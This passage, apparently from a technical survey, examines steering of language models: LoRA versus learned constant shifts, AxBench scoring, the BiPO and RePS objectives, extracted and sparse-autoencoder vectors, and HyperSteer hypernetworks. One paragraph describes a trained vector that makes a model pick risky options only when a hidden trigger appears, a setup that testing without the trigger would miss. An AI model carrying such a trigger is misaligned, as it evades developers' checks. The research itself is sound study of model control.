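The *energy share* of the shared part is ‖F̄‖² divided by the left-hand side.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and fine-tuning changes it by (3, 1) for one question and (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the varying parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each change has squared length 10 and the shared part has squared length 9, so the shared part's energy share is 0.9. The cosine between each change and the shared part is 3/√10, or about 0.95; it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. If the changes were (3, 1) and (−3, 1) instead, the shared part would be (0, 1), with an energy share of 0.1 and a cosine of about 0.32.

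Gröger and colleagues measured both quantities at the last token of the input, for rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models. On 17 tasks with labelled answers, the average cosine was 0.91 and the shared part contained 83% of the energy. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French, the figures were 0.84 and 71%. Full fine-tuning on the tasks gave almost the same result as LoRA.

These numbers are less impressive given that a LoRA with random weights also had a cosine of 0.84 on the tasks and 0.66 on the behaviours. This is probably because the hidden states of different inputs are already similar, so multiplying them by any fixed matrix gives similar results. The direction of the shared part is better evidence that training matters. On the tasks, its cosine with a separately trained shift was 0.64 for the trained LoRA and 0.06 for the random one.

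### Running the model on one part at a time

A large share of the energy doesn't prove that the shared part causes the new behaviour. To test this, Gröger and colleagues ran trained LoRAs with one part missing. At each matrix, LoRA adds ΔWz to the output, where ΔW is the trained update and z is the matrix's input. With μ as the average of z over held-out inputs, this splits exactly:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

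In one condition the model received only the constant ΔWμ at every token, and in the other it received only the remainder. The score for each condition is the fraction of LoRA's gain over the frozen model that it retained.

The nine behaviours fall into three classes. *Traits* require the same style for every input: French, a pirate persona, a grumpy critic or bullet points. *Transformations* apply a simple rule, such as copying the input or returning its last word. *Maps* follow an arbitrary key that the model can learn only from the training examples, either a letter cipher or a table that assigns a word to each first letter.

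| Benchmarks | Gain kept with the shared part only | Gain kept with the shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

The result for transformations is the most surprising, since the right answer differs for every input, but the frozen model can already copy text, so a constant only has to turn copying on. The maps keep the least, as expected from the argument, and most of their loss comes from the lookup table, which keeps 64%, compared with 84% for the cipher.

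On the tasks, the two columns add up to far more than 100%, so either part alone can produce much of the gain. The constant is enough for most of the gain but isn't necessary for it, since two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75% of the gain. The result also depends on where the average is taken. When Gröger and colleagues computed μ over all positions of the prompt instead of only its last token, the constant kept 70% of the task gain and the remainder kept 93%, which reverses the order. They take this to mean that what LoRA adds at the last token matters most. The evidence that a constant can produce most of the gain is still much better than the evidence that LoRA produces it by means of a constant.

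The shared part can also account for more of the energy while producing less of the effect. Training the same matrices without the low-rank limit raised the shared part's fraction of the energy at the matrices from about 90% to 95%, but reduced the fraction of the trait gain it kept from 87% to 69%.

### Training a constant from the start

If a constant shift is enough, training one directly should work, and learned shifts did match LoRA's average accuracy on these 17 tasks. The two methods could still have different abilities despite equal averages, so Gröger and colleagues also compared which questions each newly solved. When one method newly solved a question, the other also did 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as closely, at 82% to 85%.

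The tasks make this result somewhat more likely, because they are classification and question answering with short answers, mostly from a fixed set of options. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.718, below LoRA's 0.745, with the same number of training steps, so we can't tell from this comparison what much longer training would add.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports a less even match. On four models and six tasks, a version with one vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average. LoRA scored between 2.2 points below full fine-tuning and 0.8 above. The vector version's largest shortfall was on ListOps, a test of long-context processing, where Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3 with the vectors, 78.0 with LoRA and 77.1 with full fine-tuning. But on the two smallest models, the vector version beat LoRA on that test.

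The paper's main method, which came closer to full fine-tuning, adds a correction that depends on the hidden state:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where φ is either a simple nonlinear function or nothing at all. So the paper's first-order link between weight updates and hidden-state changes doesn't imply that a constant will do. The paper also proves a limit on the link. A layer outputs x + F(x), its input plus its own contribution. Changing the weights inside F alters F(x) and leaves x alone, whereas a linear adjustment placed after the layer acts on the sum and can't in general treat the two separately.

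### Constants in two other kinds of training

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found a nearly constant change when studying *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered across its training examples. For instance, a model trained on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities can name the real city that this label stands for. In another task, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios afterwards describes itself as risk-seeking.

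Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors it added to 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly every pair of vectors lay along the same line. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all tasks except a set of backdoor tasks, where both failed the final test. The researchers suggest that the model already has a representation of a concept such as riskiness, which many of its computations use, so pushing towards it would change both the model's choices and how it describes itself.

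For the city and function tasks, the program added the vectors only at the codename's tokens, so they were not fully constant. The researchers had chosen by hand part of how the steering depended on the input.

Reinforcement learning gives similar results. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, after training on the same kind of problem.

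| Model | Frozen | Learned shifts | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The near-zero starting scores make the improvement look larger than it is. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, so a frozen model could solve a problem and still score zero. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills. But this conclusion rests on what they call a "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains, which is most of what the experiment would need to show.

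A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence because it doesn't need the assumption. The researchers trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which closed more than half of the gap between the frozen model and full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely. It mostly promoted the word "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. One short word can't teach a model mathematics, so this part of the improvement must come from selecting an ability the model already had. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adding "Step" also helped, though the vector itself had a weaker effect there.

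### Whether a constant can carry something new

A constant can add something new even though it can't compute anything from the input. So the last step of the argument, that the ability was already there because a constant is enough, doesn't follow.

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies what networks can compute when their weights are random and frozen and training changes only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. In a common kind of network, a very negative bias switches a unit off, so training the biases can choose which random units contribute. With enough units, some choice will approximate a useful function, but it would be odd to say that the random network already had that ability. A learned shift has far less freedom, with only one number for each dimension of the residual stream. Still, the example shows that when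 training only added constants produces an ability, it doesn't logically follow that the model already had it.

Learned shifts can also store facts. Gröger and colleagues trained them on tables of arbitrary pairs. As the tables grew, the number of correct answers rose to 216 at 300 entries, then fell to 115 at 500. So the shop's formality shift could easily store the new 14-day refund limit as well.

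In another experiment, the researchers averaged 24 shifts, each trained on a different table, and then trained a second vector to hold the entries of one new table. With only the average, the model behaved as if looking something up and invented an entry 98% of the time. With only the second vector, it wrote ordinary text. With both, it returned the right table's entries 99% of the time. The frozen model could already use a table, and training supplied the contents.

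Gröger and colleagues therefore count an ability as already present only if a constant shift works on inputs unlike those in training. With a shift trained on eight entries of the lookup table, the model correctly answered 28% of prompts about those entries and 0.1% of prompts about the others. With eight examples of a trait, the shift reached 59% of its full gain on new instructions, which memorising eight answers can't explain. The distinction isn't always this clear. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on pairs of medical terms and identifiers were fastest to learn the pairs they already partly encoded. Training on those pairs seems to strengthen a weak association, which is partly selecting and partly adding.

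A more independent check is to look for the ability before any training. Gröger and colleagues made up six rules that turn a list of invented words into one of three answers, then tested whether a linear readout could recover the answer from the frozen model's hidden states. For rules based on the first letter or the number of words, the readout scored 0.77 to 1.00 and the learned shift scored 0.70 to 1.00. For rules based on the number of letters or vowels, and for random labels, both stayed near chance (0.33). Across four models, no shift learned a rule that the readout had missed.

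This is the best support for the selection argument, though the rules are simple and the results fall into two clusters, so they provide little evidence about partly present abilities. The results also show that fine-tuning can do more than select existing abilities. On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.55 and 0.52 on two models where the shift scored 0.37 and 0.36. Those LoRA scores are low but above chance, even though the readout had found no existing ability to select.

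### Early checkpoints and examples in the prompt

If pretraining creates the abilities that a shift selects, shifts should fail on a model early in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens, a shift could raise average accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86, but accuracy on the other 14 tasks was still no better than that of always giving the most common answer.

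They also trained each checkpoint to answer in languages with their own non-Latin script, such as Thai. The table shows how many of the 42 writing systems appeared in most of the model's answers. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Adjustment | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA, shared part only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, shared part removed | 0 | 0 |
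| Learned shift | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the early checkpoint, LoRA worked only with both of its parts together, whereas a constant was enough at the later one. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model developed the capacity between the two checkpoints, and that LoRA had earlier made up for what the model lacked.

The same table could also mean that the model already had some of the ability to write Thai at 9 billion tokens, in a form that only an input-dependent change could reach. Each LoRA trained on only 160 answers, and it seems unlikely that so few could teach a model to write Thai from nothing. The scoring checked the script and rejected repetitive text, but it didn't check whether the Thai was any good. If we say an ability exists only once a constant can bring it out, then constants bring out existing abilities by definition. The readout test avoids this circularity, but the writing-system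 test doesn't.

Worked examples in a prompt change no weights, so they are the clearest case of using what the frozen model can already do. Gröger and colleagues found that, with four examples in the prompt, the part of the change shared across inputs was enough on its own to keep 64% of the gain on traits and 46% on transformations, compared with 87% and 89% for a LoRA trained in the same runs. The shared parts of the two methods were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine of at most 0.04 on these behaviours, although the overall changes in hidden states became more alike in later layers. So a model can select an existing ability through a constant change or through one that varies a good deal with the input, and the lack of a constant change doesn't mean that training added an ability.

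### What the trainer chooses and what the frozen model decides

For control, the useful part of this work is less the question of what counts as new than the division of labour. The effect of a small learned shift v on the rest of the model is approximately

J(h)v

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the later layers' output with respect to the hidden state h. The trainer picks v, and the frozen model supplies J, which varies with the input.

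In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still behaved conditionally on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change the last token's query so that attention picks up the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original queries, the effect disappeared. A constant adjustment can therefore have an effect that depends on the prompt, and a developer who tested this model only on prompts without the trigger would have missed the risky behavior.

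The same vector can also have different effects in closely related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained on the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the base version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but they lowered accuracy in the instruction-tuned version. Updating the underlying model can therefore stop an unchanged adjustment from working, so the developer needs to test the two together again.

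When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors pointed in quite different directions. Vectors that agree on the training task may still behave differently on inputs the trainer never checked.

In principle, LoRA and the other input-dependent forms give the trainer more control, because training can set different changes for different inputs. But if the same simple change fits all the examples, training may produce about the same change for every input. With LoRA, the shop could train on examples where the model is formal with most customers but warmer with those who are upset. A constant shift would produce this distinction only if the frozen model already represents how upset a customer is and responds to the shift differently in the two cases.

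## Whether the intended behaviour appears

To measure efficacy, a developer has to score how far the intended behaviour appears in a model's answers. For formality, the developer could subtract the average score without the adjustment from the average score with it. Some behaviours are easy to score. For example, a program can check whether an answer ends with a required sentence. For formality, or for bringing up a certain subject, researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. The result then depends on the judge and the test questions as well as on the adjustment. It also depends on the details of training. In one case, changing those details moved the same kind of adjustment from the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

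### How AxBench scores an answer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector on a single task, working a given concept into an answer whatever the question. The concepts include rental services, C++ syntax and fantastical worlds in stories. The comparison used 500 concepts in each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

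Each concept in AxBench has 144 training examples. In half of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. In one example, the question is what a fixed asset is in finance and the concept is biochemical compounds, so the answer compares a fixed asset to a protein. A frozen model would almost never write this. Formality, by contrast, suits nearly any answer, so a method that does badly on AxBench might still make the shop's model formal.

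To test a steering vector, the researchers give the model ten new instructions per concept and generate up to 128 tokens at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), its relation to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, or 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with scores of (2, 1, 2) gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer with (2, 0, 2) gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A vector that makes the model talk about enzymes and ignore the question therefore gets 0. Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the best strength for the concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

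The concept score measures efficacy, and the other two cover a small part of specificity. The instruction score is lenient because the judge must consider only whether the answer is on topic, not how informative it is. An answer that gets the definition of a fixed asset wrong can still score 2.

Because the three scores are whole numbers, the harmonic mean of one answer can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Any answer with a nonzero mean therefore has a mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.6 means that at least 40% of the answers scored 0 on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency.

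### Prompting ahead of every adjustment

The table gives the average overall scores. *Difference of means* is the extracted vector that one gets by subtracting average hidden states:

v = (mean of h over text with the concept) − (mean of h over text without it)

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced *ReFT-r1*, which trains one direction both to produce a concept and to detect it. Adding the direction to the model's hidden states should produce the concept in its output, and a hidden state's component along the direction should be large where the text already contains the concept.

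| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
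| Learned shift, one layer | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting had the best average, but its lead comes from the 9B model; on the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well. The 9B model was much better than the 2B model at following a written request for the concept, while LoReFT did only slightly better on the larger model and LoRA did a little worse. None of the methods was dependable. The averages imply that at least 10% of prompted answers scored 0, as did at least 38% of answers with LoRA and at least 76% with the difference of means.

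GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, instructing the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. These prompts were more detailed than a simple request, but they are still a fair baseline because a developer could generate prompts the same way.

Other parts of the design helped some methods and hurt others. The researchers chose the best strength per concept for every vector, but made no such choice for LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning. The vectors scored low despite this advantage. LoRA changed only the attention output matrix in a handful of layers, which is a weak version of the method. The training examples for a mathematical concept used mathematics problems, whereas the test instructions were general. This mismatch can't affect prompting, which uses no training examples.

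AxBench also measures how well a method detects a concept in existing text. The detection score is the chance that a passage containing the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A *linear probe*, a direction trained only to tell the two kinds of passage apart, scored 0.940 on detection but 0.098 on steering. The difference of means scored 0.942 on detection and 0.239 on steering. So a direction can detect a concept very well and still steer the model poorly when added to the hidden state.

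That gap matters for the learned shift in the last row. To save compute, Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the learning rate and other training settings of the vector methods by their detection scores on ten concepts, rather than by how well they steered. The learned shift scored 0.912 on detection, so its settings suited that task.

### Three training objectives

The shift's average of 0.026 is odd, because learned shifts matched LoRA on the 17 tasks that Gröger and colleagues used. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected the training objective. In AxBench, the shift learned by *imitation*, which means making the example answers likely:

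L = −Σ log P_v(next token of y_c)

Here y_c is the answer with the concept, P_v is the model's probability when the program adds the vector v, and the sum runs over the tokens of y_c. All probabilities are conditional on the instruction. A preference objective also uses y, an ordinary answer to the same instruction, and trains the model to favour one of the two answers over the other.

*BiPO* (bi-directional preference optimisation), which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares both answers with the frozen model's probabilities P:

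Δ = log [P_v(y_c) / P(y_c)] − log [P_v(y) / P(y)]

L = −log σ(dβΔ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and d is +1 when the program adds the vector v and −1 when it subtracts it. Adding v should therefore favour the answer with the concept, and subtracting it should favour the ordinary answer.

The comparison with the frozen model can let training stop too early. Suppose the frozen model gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −60 and the answer with the concept −150. A vector that changes these to −80 and −130 has Δ = 20 + 20 = 40. The loss is then −log σ(4), or about 0.02, so further training can reduce it very little. But the answer with the concept is still so much less likely than the ordinary one that the model will hardly ever write it. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue more generally that BiPO keeps a model close to its original probabilities, which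 makes it poorly suited to producing behaviour that is very unlikely under the frozen model.

Their own objective, *RePS* (reference-free preference steering), drops the ratios:

Δ⁺ = (w/|y_c|) log P_v(y_c) − (1/|y|) log P_v(y)

w = max(log P(y) − log P(y_c), 1)

L⁺ = −log σ(Δ⁺)

The vertical bars denote the number of tokens in an answer. The frozen model now enters only through the weight w, which is larger when the wanted answer is less likely. In the example, w is 150 − 60 = 90. If both answers have 100 tokens, the same vector gives Δ⁺ = 90 × (−1.3) + 0.8 = −116.2 and a loss of about 116. The vector therefore still needs much more training, whereas with BiPO its training was nearly finished.

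RePS adds a matching term for runs in which the program removes the vector's direction from the hidden state instead of adding it:

h → h − [max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²] v

In those runs the ordinary answer should win, so the same vector can later serve to suppress the concept.

In the worked example, nearly all of the loss comes from the first part of Δ⁺, which is plain imitation with a weight of 90. So when the concept is very unlikely, RePS is closer to imitation than it looks from its formula. This fits Wu, Yu and colleagues' finding that vectors trained with the two objectives point in similar directions for the same concept.

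The paper also changed how strength is used in training. Each training step uses a random strength, from 2 to 20 for vectors in the Gemma-2 models and from 20 to 200 for those in the newer Gemma-3 models. Because hidden states are large, a vector has to be large to have any effect on them, and gradient descent would need many steps to reach that size. The learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and the strengths scale them up to the size of the hidden states. Random strengths also made steering scores vary much less across training settings. The paper's comparison trained imitation with random strengths too, so its version of imitation is better than the one in AxBench.

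### RePS from 2 to 27 billion parameters

The next table uses AxBench's scoring. The learned shift is a single vector at one layer. LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4 and act at four layers.

| Method and objective | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Learned shift, imitation | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
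| Learned shift, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

For the learned shift, RePS scored higher than imitation in every setting. The gain was about 0.1 in the first two columns, but 0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained once per setting. When they repeated identical runs on a small development set, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, so the gains on the two larger models are weak evidence that RePS is better than imitation.

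BiPO did far worse, scoring 0.199 with the vector at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.217 at layer 20 of the 9B model, so the researchers left it out of the tests on the larger models. These scores come from the developers of a rival method, who trained imitation and RePS with random strengths but kept BiPO's at 1. However, they cite separate work by Turner and colleagues, who also found BiPO less effective in a production-sized model, Google's Gemini.

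On the 2B model, adjustments trained with RePS outperformed prompting. On models of 9B and above, prompting outperformed every adjustment. The RePS vector reached 83% of prompting's score on the 9B model at layer 20, 83% on the 12B model and 82% on the 27B model. Better training narrowed the gap that AxBench had found, but these figures give no sign that the gap closes as models grow. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried varying the strength by token, changing it over the course of an answer, and writing new training examples for the cases that failed, but the gains were negligible.

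The table is sound for comparing methods on one model, but less so for comparing models, because size alone may not explain the differences in their scores. The Gemma-3 models are a newer family, and their answers could run to 768 tokens instead of 128. Scores for prompted answers rose with the length limit in almost every model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores. They also used only 100 concepts for the larger models and corrected the mismatch between training and test instructions.

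The most surprising result is that the ranking of the methods changed between the 2B and 27B models. At layer 10 of the 2B model, LoRA scored higher than the single vector, and LoReFT matched the vector. On the 27B model, the vector scored 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436, even though LoRA and LoReFT have more trained parameters and can vary their effect with the input.

Tuning may explain part of this. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched seven layers for the best place to put the vector in each larger model, and found that the choice greatly affected the results. They kept LoRA and LoReFT at four preset layers. They did not search fully for good training settings for LoReFT on the 27B model, because that would have taken too many runs, and they say that a longer search might raise the scores of both methods. They also used RePS-trained vectors to help choose the three concepts in their development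 set, which may have slightly favoured the combination of RePS and vectors.

LoReFT is also at a disadvantage here because it edits only the prompt. Its effect may fade over a long answer, and answers on the larger models could be six times as long. This can't explain LoRA's result, since LoRA acts on every token. The reversal does show that one vector can beat more flexible adjustments when each gets an ordinary amount of tuning. It is an open question whether the flexible ones would still lose after thorough tuning.

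### The same vector at 0.072 and at 0.663

Comparing the two papers may be more useful than either ranking. Both trained a single vector by imitation, added it at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and used the same judge, scoring formula and 128-token limit. AxBench's vector scored 0.072, while the later paper's scored 0.663. The average over all four settings rose from 0.026 to 0.650, which would put the vector above LoRA in AxBench's table.

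Several details of training had changed. On the 2B model, the learning rate was 0.04 instead of 0.01, and training made six passes through the examples instead of three. Training used random strengths. The researchers also chose the settings by steering score rather than by detection.

The strengths used at test time may have mattered too. The vector was trained at a strength of 1, but AxBench multiplied each test strength by the vector's largest reading on text used for detection. After this multiplication, the 14 strengths tested may not have included one near 1. No experiment changes these details one at a time, so we can't say which of them caused the poor results.

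A low score therefore shows that one way of training and testing an adjustment failed, not that the form of adjustment can't work. If a vector scores 0.072, other vectors of that kind might still do better, whereas a score of 0.663 shows that they can do at least that well. Similarly, a better prompt might have beaten the ones GPT-4o mini wrote. The reliability of a ranking of forms depends on the effort put into each, so a developer who reads one should check how the researchers chose the settings and on what measure.

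Switching from AxBench's recipe to the later one raised the score by about 0.6 on the 2B model at layer 10, compared with about 0.1 for switching from imitation to RePS. For someone who wants a working adjustment, it makes sense to look at the learning rate and the range of strengths before the objective.

### Trained and extracted vectors

Extracted vectors take less compute than learned shifts because they need no gradient descent. AxBench's difference of means is one example. Gröger and colleagues compared extracted vectors with learned shifts on the nine behaviours and 18 models described earlier. They tried the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and the change that worked examples in a prompt cause in the hidden state of the last token. They applied each vector at either the single best layer or every layer, giving six variants.

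The researchers used 200 instructions to choose one of five strengths for each variant, then tested the variants on 800 other instructions. They kept the variant that did best on those 800, which favours extraction. Even so, the learned shift averaged 0.68, while the best extracted vector averaged 0.17.

| Behaviour | Learned shift | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
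| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate persona | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Three transformations | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Two maps | 0.83 | 0.23 |

For the four traits, the score is how much closer the answer's wording is to a reference answer than the frozen model's answer is, so 0.43 for French doesn't mean that 43% of the answers were in French. For the transformations and maps, the score is the share of answers that match exactly. The average of 0.68 combines these two measures. No model judge produced these scores, and they are not on AxBench's scale.

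The maps also exaggerate the general advantage of training, because a difference between average hidden states is unlikely to contain an arbitrary table. On the traits alone, training scored 0.45 and extraction 0.20, with bullet points accounting for nearly all of the 0.20. Extraction seems to work very well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, which the average doesn't show.

A poor recipe could also explain this result, since the search covered only five strengths, but a second experiment makes this less likely. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, using the benchmark's judge and scoring prompts. They trained one vector per layer and chose the learning rate by steering score.

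| Method | Overall | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Concepts scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 |
| Learned shift, every layer | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 |
| Difference of means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 |
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 90 |

The answers here were 64 tokens long and each concept had only two test instructions, so 0.867 isn't comparable to AxBench's own scores. The experiment also had no prompted answers, so we can't tell whether the shift would have worked better than a prompt.

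In the last row, the difference of means at layer 20 scored 0.180, nearly the same as the 0.178 AxBench reported for the same method at the same layer. Both scores are low, although the two groups used different instructions and answer lengths. Published scores for learned shifts, at layer 20 or at every layer of this model, range from 0.001 to 0.867. The difference of means therefore seems to be a weak method on this benchmark, whereas the learned shift's low score was due to one particular recipe.

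The separate scores also show how extraction fails. At its best strength, the vector at layer 20 mostly had too little effect. The answers stayed on topic, scoring 1.92 out of 2, but the concept scored only 0.18. Increasing the strength doesn't solve the problem, because the text becomes incoherent before the concept appears often enough. With the vector in every layer, doubling the best strength cut the overall score from 0.207 to 0.017.

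### The dispute over sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have had a similar argument, over selection and labels, about another source of steering vectors, the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a list of many thousands. The features are learned without labels, so researchers label them afterwards, usually by giving a language model the text on which each feature is active. AxBench took its concepts from such labels and steered with the matching features. These features scored 0.165 on average, below the difference of means.

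In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to how the feature affects the output. When they strengthened a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model began repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". They therefore score each feature by its effect on the output, strengthening it on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and checking whether the words it points towards become likely.

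With only the features that did well on this test, the AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench results. The filter explains only part of the difference, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Something else in their set-up also helped, and at layer 31 it helped more than the filter did. Dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average, so the filtered scores aren't directly comparable with LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580, which cover all 500 concepts, including those with no good feature.

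Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They give each feature the tag that best matches the posts where it is active, and keep only the 50 best matches in each forum. With these labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, steering on several forums came close to AxBench's LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B but remained below prompting.

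However, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on those, probably because the new labels are simpler, and a LoRA trained on them might have improved as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched the topic but got a concept score of 0 from the judge, so some of the failures in all of these tables may be scoring errors by the judge.

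Both papers show that some features steer well, but a developer usually starts with a behaviour in mind and needs a feature that produces it. If the shop wants formal answers and the autoencoder has no feature for them, a better way of choosing among its features won't help, whereas a learned shift requires only examples of the behaviour.

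## Modules that produce an adjustment from a written instruction

A learned shift needs new examples and a new training run for each behaviour. If the shop wanted formal answers all year and cheerful ones during a holiday sale, it would have to train twice. A *prompt-conditioned module* would avoid the second run. It is a trained network that takes an instruction, such as "Answer in formal English", and outputs the adjustment. Ideally, it also works for instructions that weren't in its training data.

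Modules of this kind are *hypernetworks*, which are networks whose output is a set of parameters for another network. Ordinary training finds one set of parameters θ for one task. Training a hypernetwork H means finding a function that gives suitable parameters for each task t:

θ = H(t)

For steering, t is the instruction, sometimes together with the user's prompt, and θ is a vector or a LoRA update. During training, the frozen model uses θ to predict an example answer, and only H changes. The idea predates most work on steering. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes a hypernetwork that generates adapters. In that paper, the model also received the task description as part of its input, so the adapters supplemented the written instruction.

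### HyperSteer: one vector per instruction and prompt

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, train a hypernetwork that outputs a single steering vector. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the frozen model without the last few layers, so it can already process instructions to some extent.

Suppose a user asks for the basics of area and perimeter, and the instruction is to refer to measurements. The frozen model first processes the user's prompt, and the program stores the hidden states from layer 20. The hypernetwork then processes the instruction, using *cross-attention* in each of its layers to draw on the prompt. The queries come from the instruction's tokens, and the keys and values come from the stored hidden states. A small network turns the final hidden state of the instruction's last token into a vector Δ. The program adds Δ to the frozen model's hidden states at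 layer 20, at every token position, and the model writes its answer. The steered answer worked out the perimeter of a rectangle 3 metres by 4, while an answer steered by a prompt just defined the terms.

The training data come from AxBench and contain about 16,000 instructions with 72 example answers each. Sun and colleagues compared a variant that reads only the instruction, one that reads the instruction and the user's prompt as a single text, and one that uses the cross-attention described above. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 for instructions that were in the training data but were tested with new user prompts ("seen") and for instructions that were not in the training data ("unseen").

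| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, both as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

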